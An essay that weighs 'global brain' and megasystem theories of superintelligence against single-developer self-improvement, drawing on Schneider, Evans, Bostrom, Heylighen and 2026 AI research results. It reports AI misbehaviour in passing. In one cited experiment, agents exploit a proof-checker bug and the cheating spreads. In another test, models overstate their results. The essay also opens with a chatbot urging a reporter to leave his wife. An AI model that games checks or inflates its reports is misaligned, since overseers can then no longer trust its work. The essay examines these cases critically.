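Schneider uses the term "AI megasystem" for a set of linked AI services that behaves as a larger system. Alphabet's services would form a proprietary megasystem. Services from several companies would form a hybrid megasystem, whether the companies cooperate or compete. She also suspects that governments run "shadow megasystems", which secretly combine data from public services with data from their own sensors.

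The classic control problem in AI safety concerns a single system that outthinks its makers. The megasystem control problem, which Schneider first described with Kyle Kilian in 2023, concerns a combination of connected services, and it can arise even if each service behaves well in its maker's tests. When the Bing chatbot produced messages urging a reporter to leave his wife, Microsoft could alter it, but nobody has the same power over a combination of services from rival companies and countries. Schneider compares the usual focus on single models to trying to explain how a flock moves by studying one bird.

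Interactions between simple programs have already gone wrong. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software that tracked each other's prices for a textbook about flies. One seller had set its program to charge 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the other had set its program to charge about 1.2706 times. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book reached nearly $24 million before anyone stepped in.

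Schneider's own example is an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated players learned to hoard objects during hide-and-seek so that their opponents couldn't use them. The players developed strategies that nobody had planned, but the experiment is weaker evidence for her argument because OpenAI owned both teams and the world they played in.

Neither case comes close to the "ultra-intelligent" factions that Schneider fears AI services might form. Such a faction would have to solve problems that its parts could not. She gives good reasons to expect connected systems to behave in surprising ways, but surprising behavior can just as easily be unintelligent, as it was with the booksellers' programs.

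She may also be too pessimistic about controlling something that nobody owns. On 6 May 2010, automated trading by many firms helped to drive the Dow Jones share index about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. Prices began to recover after a Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. The exchange could do this without owning the traders because their orders had to pass through it. AI services that deal with one another across the Internet usually have no common point where they could be paused, so somebody would have to build one.

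Schneider told Markowitz that she wants international talks and research into the internal workings of whole networks of models. Researchers can already trace some of the internal steps a single model takes to reach an answer. Doing this for a hybrid megasystem would require competing companies to open their models to the same investigators, which they have little reason to do unless a government makes them.

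Her co-author Mark Bailey described a military version of the problem in a 2025 podcast, Hunt's *The Coming Collision of Consciousness and Technology*. If AI systems advise commanders at several levels, an odd result at one level feeds into decisions at the next. A human check at every step would catch some of these errors but slow the army down, and Bailey expects competition with rivals to gradually weaken such checks.

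Before anyone can control a megasystem, they have to know what is in it. Schneider calls this the "network identification problem". The traveller's airline might take its maps from Google, rent its servers from Amazon and buy its chatbot from OpenAI, and each supplier might use the data it receives for different purposes. The traveller can't tell which of these networks she belongs to. Schneider thinks specialists often couldn't either, because networks share parts and some participants hide. As a result, a person may not know the nature of the system they are part of, or even how many such systems there are, a situation she calls "system externalism".

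Schneider doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons for this. A megasystem may have a definite boundary that nobody can see, in which case better records of who receives which data would help find it. Or it may have no definite boundary, and then the number of global brains would be indefinite, like the number of clouds in an overcast sky.

In a footnote, Schneider suggests measuring integration with tools such as integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that scores how far the causal powers of a whole exceed those of its parts. This choice is awkward because an exact calculation is feasible only for very small systems. The theory also excludes all but the most integrated of any set of overlapping systems, whereas she expects global brains to overlap.

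### Part of the system, or only its user?

Schneider wrote the paper for other philosophers to respond to, and in 2025 she told Hunt that it was the subject of a journal special issue. No replies seem to have been published yet, so the argument's weak points have had little discussion in print.

The fourth premise adds almost nothing to the other three. The third premise already places people inside a global brain as nodes, and the definition lists human users among a global brain's nodes. It follows from the meaning of the words that they become "part of" it.

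Schneider could accept this and say that only the second and third premises ever mattered. She could also point out that the system depends on its users under any definition. Google would lose most of its live traffic data if every driver switched off their phone. Losing one driver's data would make no noticeable difference, but neither would losing one neuron from a brain.

However, a system can depend on people who are not part of it. A bakery would close without its customers, but they are not part of the bakery. Mutual influence does not make them part of it either. What the customers buy today affects what the baker makes tomorrow, which affects what they buy next. On this comparison, a person with a smartphone is only a customer of Google.

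Schneider's best reply is to look at a larger system that contains both sides, as the local economy contains both the baker and the customers. She came close to this in the podcast, where she said that people and AI together are the intelligent system that deserves attention. The reply works, but it fits badly with her definition, in which the global brain is an artificial system and people are some of its nodes. The reply also makes her conclusion much less striking, because most people already accept that they are part of an economy.

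Under a narrower test, a person would be part of the system only if she does some of its work. A driver whose phone reports her speed would qualify, whether or not she means to help, but someone who only reads a weather forecast on the same phone would not. By this test, many smartphone users are parts of Google's system for some of the day, and to different degrees.

Philosophers have argued for longer about the reverse question of whether a device can be part of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that it can. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that the information in Otto's notebook is too loosely connected to his brain to count as part of his mind.

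Schneider doesn't try to settle that dispute, but she suspects that using a laptop is not enough. She finds the case for implants much stronger. Clark imagined a woman called Diva who loses the ability to do division after brain damage and recovers it with a silicon chip. Theodore Berger's artificial hippocampus, a device for people who cannot form new memories, is a real step in that direction. Schneider says its processor is still outside the body, but she argues that if it takes over some of the work of the hippocampus, it is hard to deny that it is part of the person's cognitive system, wherever it is.

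Schneider concludes that a person can be a node in a global brain without having an extended mind. This leaves her with two standards, because she treats the link between a laptop and its owner as too loose to make the laptop part of the owner's mind but close enough to make the owner part of a global brain. She can defend the difference by pointing out that the ants in a colony are also much more loosely connected than the neurons in an ant, but a system that loosely connected is a "brain" mostly by analogy.

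### Whether one exists already

Schneider is confident of the first and third premises. She finds the second hard to judge, because a global brain could have hidden abilities, but she expects it to become true within five to ten years of January 2025, if it isn't true already. By spring 2025 she was telling Hunt that global brains were emerging and that some might already exist.

Schneider is more confident in the third premise than the second allows, because people cannot be nodes in a global brain until one exists. She seems to mean that people are already nodes in services that may grow into a global brain, which is easier to accept.

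On a loose reading of her definition, the second premise is already true, but "global brain" means little more than a very large technology company's AI services. Alphabet's services draw on the Internet, recognise faces, predict traffic, include users as nodes, and adapt as data comes in. Microsoft's and Meta's might also qualify. The fifth condition excludes hardly anything, since every company controls its own products to some extent. Oddly, it does exclude a hybrid megasystem with no owner or goals of its own, although such a system could do a great deal of damage.

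Schneider could answer that the first condition is strict because a complex adaptive system organises itself, whereas Google's engineers decide how Gmail works with Calendar. This reading makes the second premise a substantive claim and explains why she hesitates over it. But she would then need to say what would count as evidence that a company's services had begun to organise themselves. Shadow megasystems make this harder, because a secret global brain could make the premise true without any public sign.

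Developments since she finished the paper support her point about integration. In 2025 Google added a conversational AI mode to its search engine and built its Gemini model into the Chrome browser. Anthropic published a common standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The standard makes it easier for services from rival companies to work together, which is how a hybrid megasystem would start.

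However, AI services can share a model without joining the same network. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models, including those behind its assistant Siri, would build on Gemini. Apple said the models would run on its own devices and servers, so a question to Siri need not reach Google.

There is much less evidence of self-organisation. Engineers wrote the connecting standard, Apple and Google negotiated their agreement, and one company can still cut off another's access to its services. So far, these links look more like the beginnings of several leashed-in global brains than of an autonomous one.

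## Superintelligence as a society of people and AI agents

In Schneider's account, a global brain can belong to one company, and most people in it may be little more than customers. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* gives people a larger role. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a Google research team, published it in March 2026. They argue that intelligence has always grown by becoming more social, and they expect the next jump to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They picture the result as a growing city rather than one giant mind.

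### Earlier jumps in intelligence

Primate species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, from which Evans and his co-authors infer that social life, rather than a difficult habitat, made primates clever. Language then let each generation build on the last without rediscovering everything. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, so they conclude that the system was more intelligent than the scribe. Large language models continue this development because they learn from the written record of human social exchange.

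The history is most convincing for language and writing. The evidence from primates is disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Human brains have also roughly tripled in size since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so individual brains improved as well as societies. The grain accounts let scribes track more barley than any of them could remember, but a person still had to work out what to do if the river flooded the granary.

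In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on 19 November 2025, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Corporations, democracies, religions and cultures do things that no person can do alone. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system of constant small improvements that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which they used to improve their own steps. The factory got better at making cars even though nobody in it knew everything about them.

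Whether this counts as superintelligence depends on the definition. A car company is far better than any one person at making cars, but it would not meet a definition that requires superiority in almost every field of thought. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires far more. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so about ten times as fast. By that definition, a superintelligence would have to outperform the organisations that Weyl calls superintelligent.

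In context, Weyl was giving advice to engineers more than making a claim about history. The Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), the abstract of his talk, sets the goal of a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence" made of people, machines and their environment. He thinks today's societies are a long way from it because they are losing common knowledge, the things everybody knows that everybody knows. When he repeated the talk in New York, the Columbia Data Science Institute reported his example that people badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate violence. A society of well-informed people can therefore still become worse at acting together, so Weyl does not believe that more connection automatically makes a society more intelligent.

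### Debate inside a single model

Evans and his co-authors also find a society inside individual AI models. They rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write. Developers train reasoning models to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

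Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted conversational features in the intermediate steps. After adjustment for length, R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain a question followed by its answer, 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation of opposing views. The differences were larger for QwQ. Conflict between perspectives, the feature closest to debate, rose 29 points in QwQ, but the main results give no figure for R1.

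Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of human debates to test whether Gemini could tell the voices apart. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this does not show that Gemini would find only one voice in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

The researchers also changed the conversation directly to test whether it makes the answers better, since counting can't show this. In a smaller version of R1, they picked out one of 32,768 patterns of internal activity, one that tends to appear with words such as "Oh!" in dialogue. They tested the model on 1,024 rounds of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per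 cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

A society of voices is only one possible explanation for the doubling. An extra "Oh!" may instead prompt the model to check its work, and the strengthened model did compare its results with the target about six more times per problem. The study's statistical analysis attributes a little over a fifth of the gain to checking and similar strategies. It counts the rest as a direct effect, but this only means that those strategies don't explain it, and it need not come from conversation.

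A further experiment tested whether conversation appears without anyone rewarding it. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for right answers and correct layout. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicts became more common. By step 120, Gemini identified two distinct voices that referred to themselves as "we" but seldom reconciled their approaches.

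The researchers also first trained some models on example dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of Countdown training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the problems, against 28 per cent for the one trained on monologues. With Llama, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. But a Qwen model that skipped this first stage eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

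Evans and colleagues conclude from this that conversational structure causes reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, which is a stronger claim than the study makes. The comparison of large models shows only that conversation and accuracy are correlated. The experiments that altered the conversation used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with R1's 671 billion, and mostly tested them on one arithmetic game. Kim and colleagues also decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

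### Mixed teams and agents that copy themselves

Outside the model, Evans and his co-authors expect people and AI to work in mixed teams, which they call "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and a person might join and leave several teams in a day. They see early signs of a larger society in OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents that stay active on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

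Agents, unlike people, can also split into copies. Suppose an agent has to rewrite a large program in another programming language. It can start fifty copies of itself, give each a part of the program, assign a few more to look for errors, merge the results, and shut the copies down. Any copy that meets a difficult part can split again. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI converted Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one language to another in under two weeks.

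### What a group of agents would need

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes four routes to superintelligence, which are larger models, new kinds of AI, AI that improves AI, and groups of agents. The group route starts with agents about as capable as a typical person. They might form an automated corporation with a single plan. Its chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so it would need fewer layers of management than a human company. Or the agents might trade with one another, using prices and auctions to divide the work without anyone in charge. Genewein and colleagues expect the better arrangement to depend on the situation.

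They argue that the collective intelligence of human organisations depends mainly on working in parallel and on the diversity that comes from specialisation. The first has a limit that engineers know as Amdahl's law. If n agents can share a fraction p of a job but must do the rest one step at a time, they finish it faster than a single agent by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

If agents can share nine-tenths of a job, ten of them finish it about five times as fast as one, but even 10,000 are less than ten times as fast. Time spent on coordination reduces the speedup further.

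Diversity matters because identical agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is no more accurate than a single agent. Today's agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues say that the gains from using such agents together often come from parallel work rather than specialisation, and that nobody yet knows how much a group of similar agents can gain from the small differences between them.

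A group also needs a reliable way to tell good work from bad. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the cheats. The agents' ability to learn from one another, which can make a group more capable, also helped the cheating spread.

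No formula yet predicts how much more intelligent a group becomes as it grows. Genewein and colleagues think it likely that large enough groups of human-level agents would reach superhuman capabilities, at least in a quantitative sense, but they say it is unclear how large the gains would be and on what range of tasks the groups would excel.

### Goertzel's superintelligent network

In *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel and Montes (2024) predict that early human-level AI systems will form a global brain with groups of people and more specialised software. This network, rather than any one AI, would then become superintelligent. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggests that the mind of a society is at present roughly like that of a young child who cannot yet follow concrete logic. Later, the society's members might form a "mindplex", in which separate minds can pass thoughts directly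 to one another, borrow each other's goals, or merge for a while and separate again.

He had earlier given AI a more central place. *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain*, an abstract that the think tank IEET posted in 2013, presents advanced AI as the "central conscious theater" of the network. The AI would give the network clearer goals and become more intelligent by learning from people and software on the Internet. This description makes people sound more like the AI's surroundings than its equals.

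Goertzel's timetable is another problem, because it would leave people very little time to change. He says a machine takeover would feel quite different if people became the machines slowly enough to experience it as a new way of being human. Yet in a more recent debate with Liron Shapira, he put human-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence only months later. In a 2015 exchange with Heylighen (*Dialogue 11.1*), he had also doubted that a flourishing global brain would appear before a single AI became dominant.

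In 2026 he was recruiting researchers, managers and investors for OpenBGI, a network of people that aims to deploy the first human-level AI. These people would help create a superintelligence, but that would not make them part of it afterwards.

### Why people would remain part of it

Most of the reasoning so far applies equally well to a society made only of AI agents. The principle that intelligence grows through social organisation does not require the members to be human. The voices in Kim and colleagues' experiments came from single models. Agents can copy themselves, specialise and trade without people. *From AGI to ASI* describes its group route entirely in terms of AI agents and leaves the question of how people would fit in outside its scope. *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence* describes the members of a mindplex as "humans and/or AI's".

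The case for superintelligence as a society of people and AI agents requires machines to depend on people. AI learned from human writing, but this is weak support, since people can owe everything to their teachers and still stop needing them. *We Are Already Post-Human* (Gardels, 2026) presents the scholar N. Katherine Hayles's view that people and computers already form a single system of thought. Hayles says that without computers we could not transport food, fly aeroplanes or run the stock market, but these examples only show that people depend on machines.

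Evans and colleagues insist that people will stay in the loop. Their main reason is that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, which they base on the United States founders' principle that power should check power. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not show that they will be, or that the society would be less intelligent without them. Some of the proposed checks, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring software, would not need a person at every step.

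Weyl argues on grounds of performance that AI separated from people lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and is less useful because it stands outside the way people produce things. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes two specific ways AI depends on people. AI companies have used up the easy supply of human writing and need new, high-quality material. And once AI can produce text and code at almost no cost, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check the results and take responsibility for them.

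Both needs may be temporary. AI can generate some of its own training material through simulation and practice, although nobody knows how far this can go. Software can already check mathematical proofs written in a suitable formal language. Scarcity also gives companies a reason to manage without people. Genewein and colleagues note that human feedback is slow and expensive, which creates pressure to give AI more autonomy. Weyl, Evans and White have a stronger argument when the question is what people want. Computing cannot replace asking the residents of a town whether they would accept a new airport, although an AI might learn to predict their answers.

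Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because something that has experiences must first connect symbols to the physical world. He calls this limit the abstraction barrier. For example, an AI trained only on pre-Newtonian science would probably not reach general relativity, since it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If Lerchner is right, a society of agents would depend on people more deeply, because it would keep needing them, or some other beings with experiences, to supply new ideas. But no one went from pre-Newtonian science to relativity alone either. It took many people, with instruments and experiments, more than two centuries, and a society of agents with laboratories might be able to do the same.

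One way to settle the question would be to remove the people and see whether performance falls. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that does just as well alone as with a large group of people. They reject the definition, partly because even such a system would need people to direct it towards things that people find worthwhile. People would then still be important for giving the system its purposes, but not for adding to its intelligence.

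Experiments with teams of people and AI have had uneven results, but many kinds of work would still suffer today if people were removed. Proponents disagree about how long this will remain true. Heylighen expects people and AI to keep compensating for each other's limitations. Goertzel and Montes expect people who remain as they are to fall behind the leading edge, though they may still flourish in their own ways.

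## Whether one developer's AI will get there first

Heylighen and Goertzel both expect a superintelligent network, though they disagree about how long people will matter to it. Their main rivals expect a single company or government laboratory to build a self-improving AI that overtakes the network before the network is organised well enough to compete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this view in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also considered whether the network might become superintelligent by itself.

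### Why Bostrom expected machines to overtake networks

Bostrom discussed five paths to superintelligence. Four closely matched Vinge's 1993 list, and the fifth was copying a human brain into software. The path he called "networks and organizations" was the gradual improvement of the connections among human minds, and between those minds and their tools and bots. Humanity had already gained a great deal this way, and Bostrom expected further gains from making communication cheaper and from reducing habits in organisations such as playing status games and hiding bad news.

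He called the possible end of this path a collective superintelligence. He defined it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Today's companies and scientific fields count as current cognitive systems, so a 50 per cent rise in world population would not be nearly enough. His example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

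The example assumes that more minds produce more discoveries. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so total output had hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. These counts are informal, and nobody in the discussion could separate the two explanations. Either one would limit what a million copies of an AI could do.

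Bostrom thought that improved networks might eventually become weakly superintelligent. He considered it more likely that they would help people build something else. His reasoning uses a simple relation:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the intelligence of a system, and O is its "optimisation power", the skilled effort that goes into improving it. R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard each further improvement is. He judged R to be high for human organisations. Enormous effort already went into improving them, yet humanity's total capacity rose by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. Organisations also decay as conditions change, so some of the effort only keeps them from getting worse. Because people run them, they can't work much faster than people do.

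According to the reading-group summary, Bostrom estimates that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Developers can also edit a digital mind, copy it as often as they like, and give all the copies the same goals. Shared goals would remove many of the disagreements that slow a company down.

The decisive moment in his account is the "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Before the crossover, if a team of fixed size works on problems of constant difficulty, O and R are both constant and intelligence rises linearly. Afterwards, O grows with I. If O = cI and R stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = (c/k)I, and intelligence grows exponentially. An organisation's members could also use their growing collective intelligence to improve the organisation, but only at human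 speed.

How far one developer would pull ahead depends on how long the rise to superintelligence takes. Bostrom argued that if it takes days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably rise together. The case for one developer's AI getting there first is then much weaker, because others have time to copy, buy or regulate what the leader has made.

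Bostrom also considered Vinge's suggestion that the Internet might "wake up". One objection is that machine intelligence is hard to build on purpose, so it is unlikely to appear by accident. Bostrom replied that it could instead come from many people working for years to improve search, data formats and software agents. The web might eventually have ample computing power and everything else it needed for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient", and could "blaze up with superintelligence" when somebody supplied it. He added that this path merges with the AI path, since the ingredient would presumably be a piece of AI.

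Language models fit part of this description. They needed the web because they learned from text that billions of people had put on it. But companies copied the text into their own data centres, trained the models there, and sold access, so most of the new capability belongs to a few firms.

### Heylighen's replies

Heylighen had begun answering this kind of argument before Bostrom's book appeared, in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that if people build an AI as intelligent as themselves by a method that can be improved, improving the method will produce a more intelligent AI, which will be better than people at designing the next one. Heylighen objected that this treats intelligence as something a closed system could have, like the brain kept alive in a vat in the philosophers' thought experiment. In his view,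 intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the world through senses and action. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a distributed network of people, computers and other technologies.

Chalmers's argument allows for an AI that designs its successor while interacting with the world through cameras, robots and a laboratory. Language models have also become a problem for the strong form of Heylighen's claim, because they learned mostly from text, without bodies, and can do a great deal of what people regard as intelligent.

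The dispute continued in *The End of the Beginning*, a 2015 collection that Ben Goertzel edited with his father Ted. It included a version of Heylighen's (2013) *Return to Eden?*, which predicted that a global brain would within a few decades know everything needed to solve people's problems, and would aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Heylighen's 2015 announcement of the book lists next a chapter by the philosopher Clément Vidal on the route from local brains to a global one. In *Dialogue 11.1*, a critic, most likely Ben Goertzel, thought a benevolent global brain plausible but saw no strong argument that it would arrive before a single AI became dominant. Judging by its number, the dialogue probably accompanied Vidal's chapter, but the objection applies to Heylighen's as well.

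This objection is about timing, so it could succeed even if Heylighen is right about all the benefits of a network. To answer it, he has to show that a lone AI would progress slowly or stall. He tries to show this in three steps in his August 2026 paper.

He starts with the number of possibilities an AI would have to search. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Outside games and texts, there is no fixed list of what could happen next. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for rust, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and for the ways its plans interfered with one another. More computing power would not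 help, because no physical computer could finish the search.

The arithmetic is right, but it rules out very little. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without examining every sequence of moves. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid the problem by learning which continuations are worth considering. His argument therefore applies to a machine that tries to evaluate everything by one fixed goal, but not to a single company's AI that has learned what to ignore. People on a network cannot search exhaustively either.

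His second step is that limited data restricts what extra reasoning can achieve. Extra reasoning helps a great deal in chess, coding and theorem proving, but societies, markets and the weather are partly unpredictable, and reliable information about them is limited. Crime statistics can show roughly where crime is likely, but no system can predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has a record of everyone's feelings and circumstances. Language models advanced quickly by absorbing knowledge that people had gathered over millennia. Now that they have absorbed most of it, he expects further training on the same material to yield less and less.

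This is a better argument than the one from 2012 because it explains how a model without a body could become so capable. The model did not need contact with the world itself, as long as somebody had it.

The third step, that self-improvement has diminishing returns, follows from the second. In Bostrom's terms, R rises. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth after the crossover is linear again. If R rises faster, progress slows. Heylighen accepts that AI can rewrite software to run more efficiently, but he compares this to faster chips, which add computing power without adding knowledge.

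He concludes that people working together, supported by AI, robots, satellites and instruments, can best gather new knowledge, and that no AI could do it alone. This is a good argument for wide contact with the world, but a company can also get that contact by renting satellites, hiring people to run laboratories and learning from its customers.

### Mathematics and ten thousand copies

On either view, a lone AI should do best at mathematics, and in 2026 it did extremely well. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and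 a computer checked the proof. One agent would have had to run continuously for a century to match those 880,000 hours of work.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

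These results are strong evidence for part of the rival view. On some problems, one firm's AI can now do in days what the world's mathematicians had not done in decades with their journals, conferences and shared websites. The agents needed no new data about the world, and nobody had to persuade them to cooperate.

The ten thousand agents were nevertheless a collective. Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence begins with a system of many smaller intellects, and it doesn't require them to be human. The usual contrast between one machine and a network combines the question of whether the thinking happens in one mind or many with the question of whether it happens inside one organisation or across the world. On Navier–Stokes, many agents did the work inside one organisation. This supports Evans and his colleagues' view that intelligence grows by becoming social, but the agents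 were copies of one firm's model, and people were hardly involved.

People contributed both before and after the model's work. Mathematicians had posed the problem, developed the theory around it and written the papers the model learned from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, the most impressive result by a single developer began with an idea from outside the company.

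In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, which needs no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Something similar happened in computer science in October, when an internal Anthropic model disproved two standard assumptions about the difficulty of basic computing problems. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026). A few experts could still add something valuable to the work of one company's model, but that kind of collaboration is far from a global brain.

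Copies work so well in mathematics because a computer can check the proofs. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts at a problem has one chance in a thousand of being right. About ten will succeed, and the chance that none will is about one in 22,000. A perfect checker accepts only the correct attempts, so the wrong ones hardly matter. A reviewer who accepts every correct attempt but also five per cent of the wrong ones would accept about 510, of which 500 would be wrong. More copies would not help, because the number of wrong answers accepted would grow as fast as the number of right ones.

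### Research that no program can check

The rival view depends above all on whether AI can do AI research, because that is how a developer would reach the crossover. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

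A doubling in seven months is fast and raises O in Bostrom's relation, but the agents' contribution is still well short of the crossover. Even if these tasks made up all of OpenAI's research and the agents did their 46 per cent instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the work would go only about 1.9 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 54 per cent. The real gain could be smaller, since people must choose the tasks, check the results and do the work that takes longer than four hours.

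OpenAI's earlier claims in 2026 suggested the same. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern. In July the company said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, had carried out the final training of a smaller one, Luna, from what The Decoder called a fairly underspecified prompt. Yet the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic had said in June that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, though it thought this might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

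Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran an outside test of the part of research that is hardest to check. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

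In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agent had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

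Both failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical fault except one, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use. AI reviewers raised many of the same points that human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions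 produced nearly all the same failures.

The study is small, and its graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. But any grader would probably have marked down a paper that exceeds the page limit and generalises from a handful of failed tests. A larger limitation is that developers have already replaced the models, so the results describe the summer of 2026 better than the end of that year.

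Heylighen cites the study as a sign that AI performs much worse than people on open-ended questions. The study supports that claim, but it gives less support to his explanation. The agents had access to data and the outside world through the web, real experiments and several outside reviewers, but they used these poorly. More connections would not obviously have helped an agent that received the right criticism and failed to act on it. The people who did better were two small teams who had worked on their questions for months, not a global network.

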